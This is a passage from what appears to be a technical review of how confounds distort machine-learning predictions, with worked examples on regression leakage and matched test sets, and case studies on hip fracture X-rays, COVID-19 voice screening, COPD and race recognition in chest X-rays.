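Researchers can also subtract the confound from the target, or from both the features and the target, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a feature correlates 0.5 with the target and 0.6 with the confound, and the confound correlates 0.3 with the target. The confound accounts for 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of the first correlation, which leaves 0.32. Dividing by the spread that remains in whatever was adjusted gives three different answers:

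- Feature adjusted: 0.32 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.40
- Target adjusted: 0.32 / √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.34
- Both adjusted (the *partial correlation*): 0.32 / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.3²)) = 0.42

Regressing the confound out of the features stops a linear model from using it in new people, but this takes one regression per feature, often thousands in all. Regressing it out of the target takes only one regression, but leaves the confound in the features. It also means that a yes-or-no diagnosis no longer has only two values.

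Giving a predictive model the confound as an extra feature does not control for it, as Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) explain in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. In ordinary regression, "controlling for" a variable means adding it as a feature, which adjusts the weights of the other features. But researchers judge a predictive model by its score, and the score goes up when the model receives another useful predictor.

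Adding the confound as an extra feature is informative if the researcher also tests a model that uses only the confound. *Prediction of cognitive performance differences in older age*, for example, compares models that use only age, sex and education with models that also use brain features. Dinga and colleagues (2020) proposed a related method that works on finished predictions. According to *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023), it estimates how much of the target's variation the predictions explain beyond what the confounds explain.

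Among the 1,000 children, group alone explains 16% of the variation in scores. Adding Model A's predictions leaves this at 16%, because Model A detects only the group. Adding Model B's predictions, which detect only the signal, raises it to about 28%, and so does adding the predictions of Model C, which uses both. The comparison therefore shows whether a model has found any signal beyond the confound, but not whether it also relies on the confound.

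### Fitting the regression inside each training fold

Most studies test their models by *cross-validation*. They split the data into parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Regressing out the confound once, before splitting, is simpler, and many studies did this. But it lets the test data influence the training data, which can push accuracy below chance.

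In a small example, a researcher has data on five patients and five healthy people, with a feature that is pure noise and a confound that matches the diagnosis perfectly. If the researcher regresses out the confound using all ten people, the feature's residuals average 0 in each group. When a patient with a residual of +2 is left out, the other four patients average −0.5, while the healthy people still average 0. A classifier that assigns people to the nearer average then labels the left-out patient healthy, because +2 is closer to 0 than to −0.5. It mislabels each person who is left out for the same reason, so its accuracy is 0%. If the researcher instead fits the regression on only the nine training people, both training averages are 0 and the classifier can only guess, which is the right result for noise.

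Snoek and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. With random data, 1,000 features and a confound perfectly correlated with the target, accuracy fell to 0%. They also predicted the sex of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. Regressing out brain size on the whole dataset pushed many results significantly below chance. When they fitted the regression separately within each training set, the scores were lower than without adjustment but clearly above chance, as expected if the brains of men and women differ in more than size.

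This error can make a real signal look like a pure shortcut. In 2013, Todd and colleagues reported that they could no longer decode from brain activity which rule a person was following once they regressed out reaction time. Snoek and colleagues suspect that the whole-dataset regression caused at least some of this loss, since another team controlled for reaction time differently and still found the signal in many places. More et al. (2020), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, also recommend fitting the regression within folds, although the methods they tested gave mixed results when the confound's distribution changed between training and test data.

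### How removing a confound can add it

Hamdan and colleagues fitted their regressions within folds and ran into the opposite problem. They wanted to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using 6,016 features of speech recordings from 126 people, half of them patients and half controls. Their model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features.

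The forest reached an AUC of 0.71 on the original features. Many people with ADHD are also depressed, and a good test should distinguish the two conditions, so the researchers regressed out a depression score along with age, sex and education. The AUC rose to 0.86, when it should have fallen or stayed the same.

To find out why, they shuffled each feature among the participants to remove any information it carried about ADHD, then regressed out the depression score.

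| Speech features given to the forest | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 |
| Original, all four confounds removed | 0.86 |
| Original, only depression removed | 0.91 |
| Shuffled | 0.51 |
| Shuffled, only depression removed | 0.84 |

The 0.84 can only have come from the depression score, which correlated 0.61 with the diagnosis. If the score is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86 for the score alone. The forest had apparently recovered almost all the information the regression was supposed to remove. Hamdan and colleagues call this *confound leakage*.

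Suppose 100 people are split evenly by a 0/1 confound, c. A 0/1 feature, x, is 1 for 25 of the 50 people with c = 0 and, by chance, for 26 of the 50 with c = 1. Regressing x on c gives the line x = 0.50 + 0.02c.

| Confound | Feature | Fitted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | +0.48 |

Before the subtraction, the feature was almost useless for guessing the confound (51 right out of 100). Afterwards it has four distinct values, each of which occurs with only one value of the confound. A decision tree can identify the confound every time by testing whether the residual is above 0, and then whether it is above 0.49 or above −0.51. If the confound matches the target in 80% of people, the tree can now predict the target with 80% accuracy from a feature that was unrelated to the target.

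Fitting within folds does not prevent this, because the test data go through the same subtraction, with the same *a* and *b*, and so contain the same four values. A linear model is safe in this example because its predictions can only rise or only fall as the residual increases, while the confound alternates between 1 and 0 across the four values.

Rounding the residuals to one decimal would also stop this leak, but it would not have helped with the speech data, where the features were continuous. There the regression leaked through the shapes of the distributions, because subtraction gives both groups the same average but does not change their shapes. If one group's values form two peaks and the other's form a single peak, the single peak may fall between the other two, and a decision tree can pick out the people in the middle.

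Hamdan and colleagues also ran an extreme version of the test on ten standard datasets, using the target itself as the confound, so proper removal should have left nothing to predict. After removal, scores fell for linear models but rose for decision trees in eight datasets and for random forests in seven. With weaker simulated confounds, whose correlations with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, the researchers saw signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets.

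They advise checking how strongly the confound correlates with the target and the features, and comparing scores with and without removal. If the score rises after removal, they recommend shuffling the features, repeating the removal and checking whether the model still beats chance. The shuffled run is a negative control, so a score above chance points to leakage. This test can miss a leak that depends on how the feature and the confound vary together. It did so in one of their simulations, where shuffling within each level of the confound revealed the leak. They know of no procedure that can rule out leakage entirely.

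A rise in the score after regressing out a confound suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a confound can also mask a real signal. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) used a linear model to predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from brain connectivity. Regressing out age raised the share of variance explained from 9.5% to 11.8%. Leakage is a less likely explanation for this rise than it would be with a random forest. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found that removing sex, age and education slightly improved the prediction of two cognitive scores, and concluded that the confounds had leaked. This evidence is only suggestive, since the confounds could also have been masking a real signal.

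*Exploring voice as a digital phenotype in adults with ADHD*, a later study, checked for leakage by repeating every analysis without confound removal, and the AUC changed by at most 0.05. This makes a leak as large as the one in the earlier speech data unlikely. The unadjusted models could still have used the confounds directly, since voice predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 and education with a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and true levels.

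### Confounds measured with error

Even a regression that works as intended subtracts only the confound as recorded. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects what it is supposed to measure, and the rest is error.

Suppose *x* and *y* each correlate 0.6 with a confound that fully explains the link between them. They then correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other, and a perfect measure of the confound would reduce the partial correlation to zero. With a reliability of 0.7, each correlation with the measured confound shrinks to 0.6 × √0.7 = 0.50, and the partial correlation is

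(0.36 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.14

At a reliability of 0.4 it would be 0.25. A researcher who found either number would probably report an association "after controlling for" the confound, although none exists.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the link, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, the false link was statistically significant 92% of the time.

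Larger samples make this worse, because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test would report a link that the confound fully explains. With 300 people, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, the test would report one 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 30,000 people, it would report one 25% of the time, even if the correlations were only 0.2. At a reliability of 0.4, the figure for 30,000 people is 76%.

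Parental education is often recorded from a single question, and Westfall and Yarkoni use it as an example of a measure whose error researchers cannot estimate from their data. Even a perfect answer would be an incomplete measure of a family's circumstances, since parents with 16 years of schooling can differ greatly in income, wealth and neighbourhood. If years of education had a correlation of 0.7 with the family's overall social position, they would account for about half of its variation (0.7² = 0.49). In the example above, regressing them out would leave a partial correlation of 0.22. A signal that remains after adjustment for parental education may therefore still reflect social position.

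Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly include measurement error. If the measure's reliability is unknown, researchers can try a range of plausible values and report where the conclusion changes. A similar problem arises when another model has to guess the confound, such as a person's sex from their writing. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, found that errors in such guesses make standard adjustments ineffective. They instead estimate how strongly the true confound relates to the target, then revise the guesses to match.

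### Adjusting for the wrong variable

A perfectly measured variable can still be the wrong one to subtract. Suppose *x* correlates 0.45 with *y* and 0.5 with *c*, and *c* correlates 0.6 with *y*. A regression that includes *c* gives *x* a coefficient of

(0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.20

If *c* is a confounder, the effect of *x* is 0.20, and the unadjusted 0.45 is too high. But the same three correlations would appear if *c* were a mediator, as when a brain disease (*x*) leads to poor health (*y*) partly through lost income (*c*). The direct effect would then be 0.20 and the effect through income 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so adjusting for income would remove more than half of the total effect of 0.45. The correlations also fit a model in which *c* is a collider, in which case the total effect would again be 0.45, and 0.20 would be an artefact of the adjustment.

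All three explanations predict the same correlations, so we cannot determine the role of *c* from the data alone. Knowing which variable changed first would help, as would experimental results.

The decision also depends on what the model is for. Chyzhyk and colleagues discuss patients who move more in the scanner than healthy people do. If doctors will use the model on similar patients, movement will still be informative, and it makes little sense to force the model to ignore it. But if one hospital's scanner happened to receive most of the patients, the model may learn to recognise the scanner, and the researchers should remove its effect. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) counts a variable that affects the images as a confound only if its association with the target differs between the sample and the population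 where the model will be used. By that definition, SES is not a confound if it relates to test scores in that population just as it did in the sample.

Many researchers regress out every variable they have instead of deciding which ones to adjust for. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, argue against this and propose measuring the bias that each set of adjustments produces in the data being analyzed. This is better than using a fixed list of covariates, but researchers still cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder with a measure computed from the data.

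Recent work on neural networks addresses when to adjust for covariates. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes the covariates during training and then averages each person's prediction over the covariates' distribution in the population, so everyone gets a prediction as if their covariates were typical. In simulations, removing the covariates only after training left a persistent bias that grew with the strength of the covariates' effect. The new method needs larger datasets when there are many confounds, and it still depends on choosing the right ones.

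### Testing the predictions

Two methods examine what the finished model does, without changing the features. One is Spisak's *partial confounder test*, which tests whether the predictions are related to the confound beyond what the target can explain. It needs only the target, prediction and confound for each person, so it doesn't require retraining the model.

The test shuffles the confound among people many times, preserving its relationship with the target but breaking any further link with the predictions. The P value is the share of shuffled copies that are associated with the predictions at least as strongly as the real confound is.

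For the 1,000 children, this amounts to shuffling the group labels among the high scorers, and separately among the low scorers. In the shuffled copies, the predictions of Models A and B match the group labels ("high" with "advantaged", "low" with "disadvantaged") about 58% of the time. The real figure for Model B is also 58%, so the test finds no bias there, but for Model A it is 100%. Cross-prediction alone could not show whether 58% was suspicious because it lacked this benchmark. Spisak's *full confounder test* checks whether the confound alone could explain a model's success. It would not reject that explanation for Model A, but it would for Models B and C.

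Spisak applied the partial test to brain-connectivity models of fluid intelligence in 999 people. The predictions depended on age and on when during the project a person was scanned, a confound that few researchers had considered. After regressing these confounds out of the features, Spisak found no remaining bias from either. In autism models trained on 866 people from many hospitals, ComBat, a popular correction method, reduced the influence of the hospital but did not eliminate it (P = 0.009).

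With 1,000 people, the test almost always detects a confound that accounts for about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 people, the confound has to account for about 12%, so a negative result in a small study is weak evidence that the predictions are unconfounded. The test can also give false positives when the *target* is measured with error. Suppose a model's predictions and SES each correlate 0.6 with children's true ability and have no other connection, and the test score measures ability with a reliability of 0.7. The arithmetic is the same as for a badly measured confound, and a partial correlation of 0.14 remains between predictions and SES. In a sample of 1,000, the test would almost certainly indicate bias even though the model had detected only ability.

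Chyzhyk and colleagues change the test set instead. Their *confound-isolating cross-validation* extends matched evaluation to confounds such as age, which have no natural groups. Starting from the full sample, an algorithm removes four people at a time, more often those whose combination of target and confound is over-represented. It stops when a fifth of the sample is left, in which the target and the confound are almost unrelated. The model is trained on everyone else and tested on this fifth.

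They tried it on fluid intelligence in adults aged 18 to 88, where age and test score correlated −0.67. On an ordinary test set, the brain-based predictions had an average error of 4.1 points, against 6.1 for models trained on shuffled scores. On the isolated set, the errors were 4.3 and 4.6, and the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.06). Age alone, with no scan, predicted the scores with an average error of 4.0 points, which suggests that the brain-based model had been estimating age from the scans.

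The method can also detect a signal that regression misses. The researchers predicted age from the scans of 9,302 people, with head movement as the confound. Regression within folds raised the average error from 4.8 to 8.2 years, which was worse than the 7.1 years for shuffled ages. On the isolated test sets, the error was 5.1 years, against 7.3 for shuffled ages, so the scans contained information about age beyond head movement.

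The methods gave different results in Chyzhyk and colleagues' one social example, where a random forest predicted the income of 8,556 people from sociodemographic and mental health data, with educational qualifications as the confound. After regression within folds, the error fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, which would suggest that the predictions did not depend on qualifications. Chyzhyk and colleagues suspect that the regression had instead added information about qualifications, much as in the ADHD study. On the isolated test sets, the forest did not reliably beat chance, but its errors varied so much between sets that this is weak evidence that qualifications accounted for all of the forest's predictive performance.

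Discarding people to balance a sample has its own risks. If the confound and the target are very closely related, the algorithm may choose nearly the same people every time, so repeated tests add little information. Snoek and colleagues also found that selecting a balanced subsample can make a model seem more accurate than it is. In the simulated dataset where this effect was strongest, the model misclassified 75% of the people removed from the sample, but only 20% of those kept.

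## Hip fractures and coughs tested on matched patients

Matched evaluation avoids the leakage that regression can cause, because it leaves the data unchanged and changes only who is in the test set. In one large medical study, a hip fracture detector's performance fell to chance on matched patients. In another, a model that appeared to detect COVID-19 from voice recordings lost most but not all of its accuracy.

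### A fracture model that relied on hospital routine

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and tested them on 5,970 others. About 3% of the images in each set came from patients with a fracture.

The researchers had 19 variables besides fracture for each image. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), pain and any recent fall. The other 14 described hospital routine, such as the department, the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Models trained on the images predicted fracture and all 19 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. Fifteen of the 19 variables were significantly associated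 with fracture, so the fracture model had many possible shortcuts.

The hospital variables predicted fracture better than the X-ray did. A model given only those variables had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. This is probably because doctors decide how urgently to scan patients based on what they suspect. Someone who cannot stand after a fall gets an urgent scan in the emergency department, while someone with a chronically sore hip gets a routine appointment.

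To test the image model, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and varied the non-fracture images. They matched each fracture image to the non-fracture image with the most similar recorded variables, using no image twice. Similarity was based on the average difference across all the variables, so matches did not have to be exact. They built three matched test sets, each using a longer list of variables, and one with randomly chosen non-fracture images. Other researchers have similarly resampled chest X-ray test sets by race.

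| Test set | Images | Mean age | Recent fall | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 61 | 19% | 0.78 |
| Random comparison images | 416 | 67 | 32% | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 75 | 40% | 0.76 |
| Also matched on BMI, pain and falls | 416 | 75 | 42% | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 411 | 74 | 40% | 0.52 |

The random set is a negative control, and its AUC of 0.77 shows that shrinking the test set did not lower performance. Matching on age and sex also had little effect, although it raised the average age by 14 years. The later drops are therefore unlikely to be due only to hip fractures being harder to diagnose in older patients.

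The original AUC was 0.28 above chance. Matching on age and sex removed 0.02 of this, the other patient traits removed 0.09, and the hospital variables removed 0.15. These figures depend on the order of matching. Balancing pain and falls also evened out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners, probably because a patient's symptoms affect where the hospital sends them. Some of the 0.09 is therefore due to hospital routine. Matching on the hospital variables first would probably have increased the drop from them.

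The final AUC of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model might have detected fractures slightly better than chance. None of the 19 variables recorded race, income or insurance. Hospital routine may partly be a proxy for them, but the study cannot show whether it is.

A model like this can mislead a doctor even if its score is accurate. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen and treats the model's score as separate evidence may count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the score with the patient traits as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the traits together.

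### Fracture detectors that work

Radiologists diagnose hip fractures from X-rays every day, so the drop to 0.52 does not mean that the images contain no sign of a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and the fully matched one. Adelaide had fewer variables to match on, so this was an easier test. But in New York, the image and all the recorded variables together gave an AUC of only 0.91, so it is hard to see how a shortcut could have produced 0.99.

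The two teams built their models differently. In New York, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A fracture can be a thin line in the bone, and this process may have erased it. The researchers accepted a simple design because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one. The Adelaide model cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. It also had twice as many training images, a higher proportion of fractures and more carefully checked labels. A matched test evaluates a model as trained, so one model can pass even if another that uses the same kind of input fails.

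Hospitals now use commercial fracture detectors. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues, 2026) assessed one on 539 patients aged 60 or over in two Danish emergency departments. The detector answered "yes" or "no" for 90% of them and "doubt" for the rest. Among the patients given a "yes" or "no", it detected 97.4% of the fractures and correctly cleared 86.5% of the patients without one. Ranking all 539 patients by the three answers gives an AUC of about 0.93.

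Christensen and colleagues did not run a matched test, but a shortcut seems unlikely to explain most of this performance. The patients were all elderly and came through emergency departments, so age and department varied much less than in New York. The developers had also trained the software on images in which radiologists had outlined the abnormalities. The software did less well on fractures that needed a further scan to confirm, flagging three of the five revealed by MRI and four of the six revealed by CT. *Artificial Intelligence in Pelvic Fracture Diagnosis and Outcome Prediction*, a meta-analysis, concludes that AI can match expert clinicians at detecting pelvic fractures on X-rays, but warns that few studies tested it on outside data.

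### How recruitment linked COVID-19 to symptoms

Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020), in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, proposed that AI could recognise COVID-19 from a forced cough recorded on a phone, even in people without symptoms. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 similar papers by July 2022, 44 of which reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.90.

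Coppock and colleagues then ran a much larger study for the UK government. It had 67,842 participants with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them infected. Participants recorded coughs, sharp breaths out and a spoken sentence. The best model had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set and 0.619 on matched participants.

Both headline figures are for the spoken sentence. Coughs gave worse results, with the AUC for a single cough falling from 0.790 to 0.561. The headline figures also come from models trained on different data. When the researchers used the same trained model for both tests, its AUC for the sentence fell from 0.800 to 0.619.

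The confound came from recruitment. Some participants joined through the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they felt ill. Others joined through a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a larger share of them than of the first group were uninfected. In the combined sample, infection and symptoms had a correlation of 0.66, compared with the 0.15 that the researchers calculated for a typical general population. Out of every 1,000 participants, 334 had both, 478 had neither, 175 had symptoms without infection and 13 had infection without symptoms. Taking part was a collider, because both infection and symptoms affected who joined.

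Labeling everyone with symptoms as infected would correctly classify 96% of the infected participants and 73% of the uninfected ones, for an AUC of 0.85. The best audio model did no better. The same seems to be true of an earlier dataset from another team, in which 84% of infected and 49% of uninfected people had symptoms. Symptoms alone would give an AUC of about 0.68 there, and the two audio models that Coppock and colleagues tested on that dataset scored 0.68 and 0.66.

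To build the matched test set, Coppock and colleagues sorted people into groups that were identical on all of these variables:

- recruitment channel
- ten-year age band
- gender
- cough
- sore throat
- shortness of breath
- runny or blocked nose
- asthma
- whether they had any symptom at all

They then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group. The final set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, compared with 11,121 people in the unmatched test set.

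### What the matched score describes

COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so symptoms partly mediate the effect of infection on the sound of a voice. Matching on them removes some of the disease's real effect on the recording. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, because people can report their own symptoms and a recording is useful only if it adds information that a questionnaire lacks. The AUC of 0.619 therefore measures what the voice adds to the reported symptoms, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the accuracy of detecting COVID-19 from a voice.

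Matching also changes the population on which the model is scored. In the matched set, 93% of both infected and uninfected people had symptoms, unlike in any ordinary population. The researchers therefore built another test set to resemble the general public, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. On this set, the audio model had an AUC of 0.733. A model using symptoms and basic facts such as age reached 0.757, and a model using all of these inputs reached 0.787.

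The increase in AUC from 0.757 to 0.787 is statistically significant, so the paper's title is slightly too strong if "improved screening" means a higher AUC. It is less clear whether the recordings would have prevented more infections. When the researchers weighed the benefit of finding cases against the downside of isolating healthy people, the model with audio was better than the one without it under some assumptions and worse under others.

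Some of the remaining accuracy may come from factors the researchers did not match on. The survey included fatigue and fever, but the researchers did not match on them, and either might affect how a person speaks. Matching on more variables would make the groups smaller and leave more people without a match. Background noise was not in the survey, so matching could not balance it. Comparisons between siblings can balance even unrecorded features of the home.

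Coppock and colleagues tried to measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from such hidden differences. They replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, then tested a simpler model. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Since none of the recordings now came from an infected person, they attributed the 0.05 above chance to unmeasured confounders. But if COVID-19 makes someone hoarse, the most similar recording may come from someone hoarse with a cold. Some of the 0.05 could then reflect a real effect of COVID-19 that other illnesses also have. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

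Hidden confounders are less of a problem for the fracture result because they usually raise a model's score on matched patients. They can more easily explain a score that stays above chance than a drop to 0.52.

### Checking that the match worked

*Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) uses a Swedish dataset to show that a claim that two groups are matched needs checking. Researchers had used the dataset's recordings of people holding a vowel to detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease more common in older people. The original publication described the patients and healthy controls as matched on age, with an average of 72 in both groups.

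Those averages had apparently counted recordings instead of people. One 80-year-old control had supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings. When each person was counted once, the patients were on average 7.7 years older than the controls. Kafentzis and Arvaniti excluded that control and found that age alone predicted COPD with an AUC of 0.71. Their best model, which used both age and voice, had a statistically indistinguishable AUC of 0.74.

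They then paired each patient with a control no more than two years older or younger, and calculated the AUC of age alone on the matched sets. It was 0.51, which confirmed that age no longer helped distinguish patients from controls. This is a better check than comparing average ages, because two groups can have the same average even if one has a much wider spread.

The best voice model without age reached 0.72 on these sets. Voice therefore probably carries some information about COPD beyond age, although differences in recording conditions could also explain the score. With only about 24 pairs, the confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.86, which covers both a nearly useless test and a good one. Precision also fell in the larger COVID-19 study, where the model's interval was 0.016 wide on the random test set and 0.05 wide on the matched one.

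### Matching the training data

If only the test set is matched, a model may fail because the input contains no usable signal or because it learned an easier shortcut instead. Matching the training data removes the shortcut's advantage, so the model has to learn something else. Coppock and colleagues compared the two approaches using the spoken sentence, and the table gives the AUCs.

| Test set | Unmatched training data | Matched training data |
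|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Matched | 0.619 | 0.635 |
| Matched, later recruits only | 0.621 | 0.604 |

Training on matched patients slightly improved the result on one matched test set and slightly worsened it on the other. This is stronger evidence than the matched test alone that the extra signal is weak, because learning the recorded symptoms would have done little to help the model trained on matched patients. It isn't conclusive, since matching reduced the training data from 25,897 people to 5,198, and a larger matched set might have produced a better model.

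The 0.760 in the first row is surprising because the recorded symptoms could not help the model during training. One possible reason is that it learned to detect how ill people sounded. Two people who both report a cough can sound very different, and people with symptoms generally sound worse than people without them. Another is that the researchers did not match the training data on recruitment channel, so the model could have learned differences between the two channels. A model trained on matched data can therefore still make predictions that follow the confound.

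Badgeley and colleagues did not train a fracture model on matched images. They had only 572 fracture images for training, so a matched set would have contained little more than 1,100 images.

Kafentzis and Arvaniti found signs that giving a model the confound during training can stop it from learning the signal. On the age-matched sets, a model trained on voice and gender had an AUC of 0.68, but adding age to the training data lowered this to 0.63. With a second algorithm, adding age lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.58, while with a linear model it raised the AUC slightly. With so few pairs, none of these differences is reliable. The finding conflicts with the advice to include covariates during training and average over them afterwards, but that method needs data from far more than 67 people.

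## Whether chest X-ray models use the race they can detect

Badgeley and colleagues had no record of their patients' race, so their matched tests could not reveal a racial shortcut. Two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, do include self-reported race. Studies of these images leave little doubt that a model can recognise a patient's race, but researchers still disagree about whether models that diagnose disease use it.

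### How well models recognise race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Black, White or Asian) from medical images alone in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The AUC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training images. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

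The networks might have been detecting something else that differs between racial groups, such as weight or disease. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from recorded characteristics alone.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

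In stratified analyses, the AUC for recognising race was 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar BMI and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with no abnormal finding. It hardly differed between age groups or between men and women. Networks trained on images from a single type of scanner or a single hospital still recognised race well.

These controls rule out the simple versions of the explanation. But two patients with the same BMI can look quite different on an X-ray, which shows how their fat, muscle and bone are distributed. Body build and disease could therefore contribute more than the 0.65 indicates.

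The researchers also could not find the signal in any one part of the image. Dimming the brightest pixels, which are mostly bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Images of 160 × 160 pixels were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 pixels gave better results than chance. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, divided each X-ray into nine squares. The AUC for telling White patients from everyone else was about 0.91 with any one square blanked out, and 0.87 or 0.88 with only a single square from the top row. Blurring the images reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but it would probably make diagnosis difficult too.

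### What the networks may be detecting

Some of the signal may come from how hospitals take the images. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually have a front-to-back image instead, often from a portable machine. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' images were front-to-back, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. The same study found that lower collarbones made a network more likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones often appear higher on portable images, so this cue may partly reflect the view.

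The view also correlates with diagnosis. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 X-rays and found that front-to-back images had more than three times the odds of being labelled with consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Models could therefore use the view as a shortcut to predict disease, but it explains little of their ability to recognise race. A model that guessed "White" for every front-to-back image and "Black" for every other one would have an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.759 − 0.689)/2 = 0.535.

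Lotter (2024) linked image acquisition to racial gaps in diagnosis. Lotter reduced such a gap by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026). *RadDiff* (2026) presents a method for describing in words how two sets of images differ. It found that the cues separating White from Asian patients were contextual rather than anatomical, and concludes that race recognition in medical imaging comes largely from non-biological confounders. That conclusion is too strong, because describing a difference doesn't measure how much of a network's accuracy depends on it.

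The evidence is clearer for ultrasound videos of the heart. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks that identified sex with an AUC of 0.85 at a new hospital, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. They then selected training data in which race was related to sex or age to varying degrees. In a set with an 80% sex bias, for example, 80% of White patients and 20% of the others were male. Across these sets, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. It was highest when race and age group matched completely. The race model was then in effect predicting age group, and its AUC equalled the AUC for recognising age group.

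A network that detected only age would predict race no better than chance in patients whose age and race were unrelated, so the test patients presumably had the same skew as the training data. When the researchers instead made race a possible shortcut for predicting sex or age, performance hardly changed. A list of each patient's other illnesses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the videos from the same hospital did.

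Age and sex cannot explain the X-ray results in this way, because those networks recognised race within every age group and in both sexes. Nobody has yet explained most of the signal that lets them recognise race from X-rays.

### Recovering race from a disease model

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease also learns to recognise race. They took such a network, which they had trained on MIMIC-CXR, froze everything except the last layer, and replaced that layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn racial cues and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". They also warned that if a model misclassified every Black patient, a radiologist looking at the same images would be unable to tell.

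The conclusion does not follow from the experiment. The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features it receives. Suppose it receives two independent features, *u* and *v*, with equal variance. If the disease score is *u* + *v* and race depends on *u* − *v*, a new last layer can recover race perfectly. Yet *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* are uncorrelated, so the disease score does not vary with race.

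Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that the frozen-network test reveals little. They repeated it on CheXpert with four networks, two of which had not been trained on any medical images.

| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 |
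| X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 |

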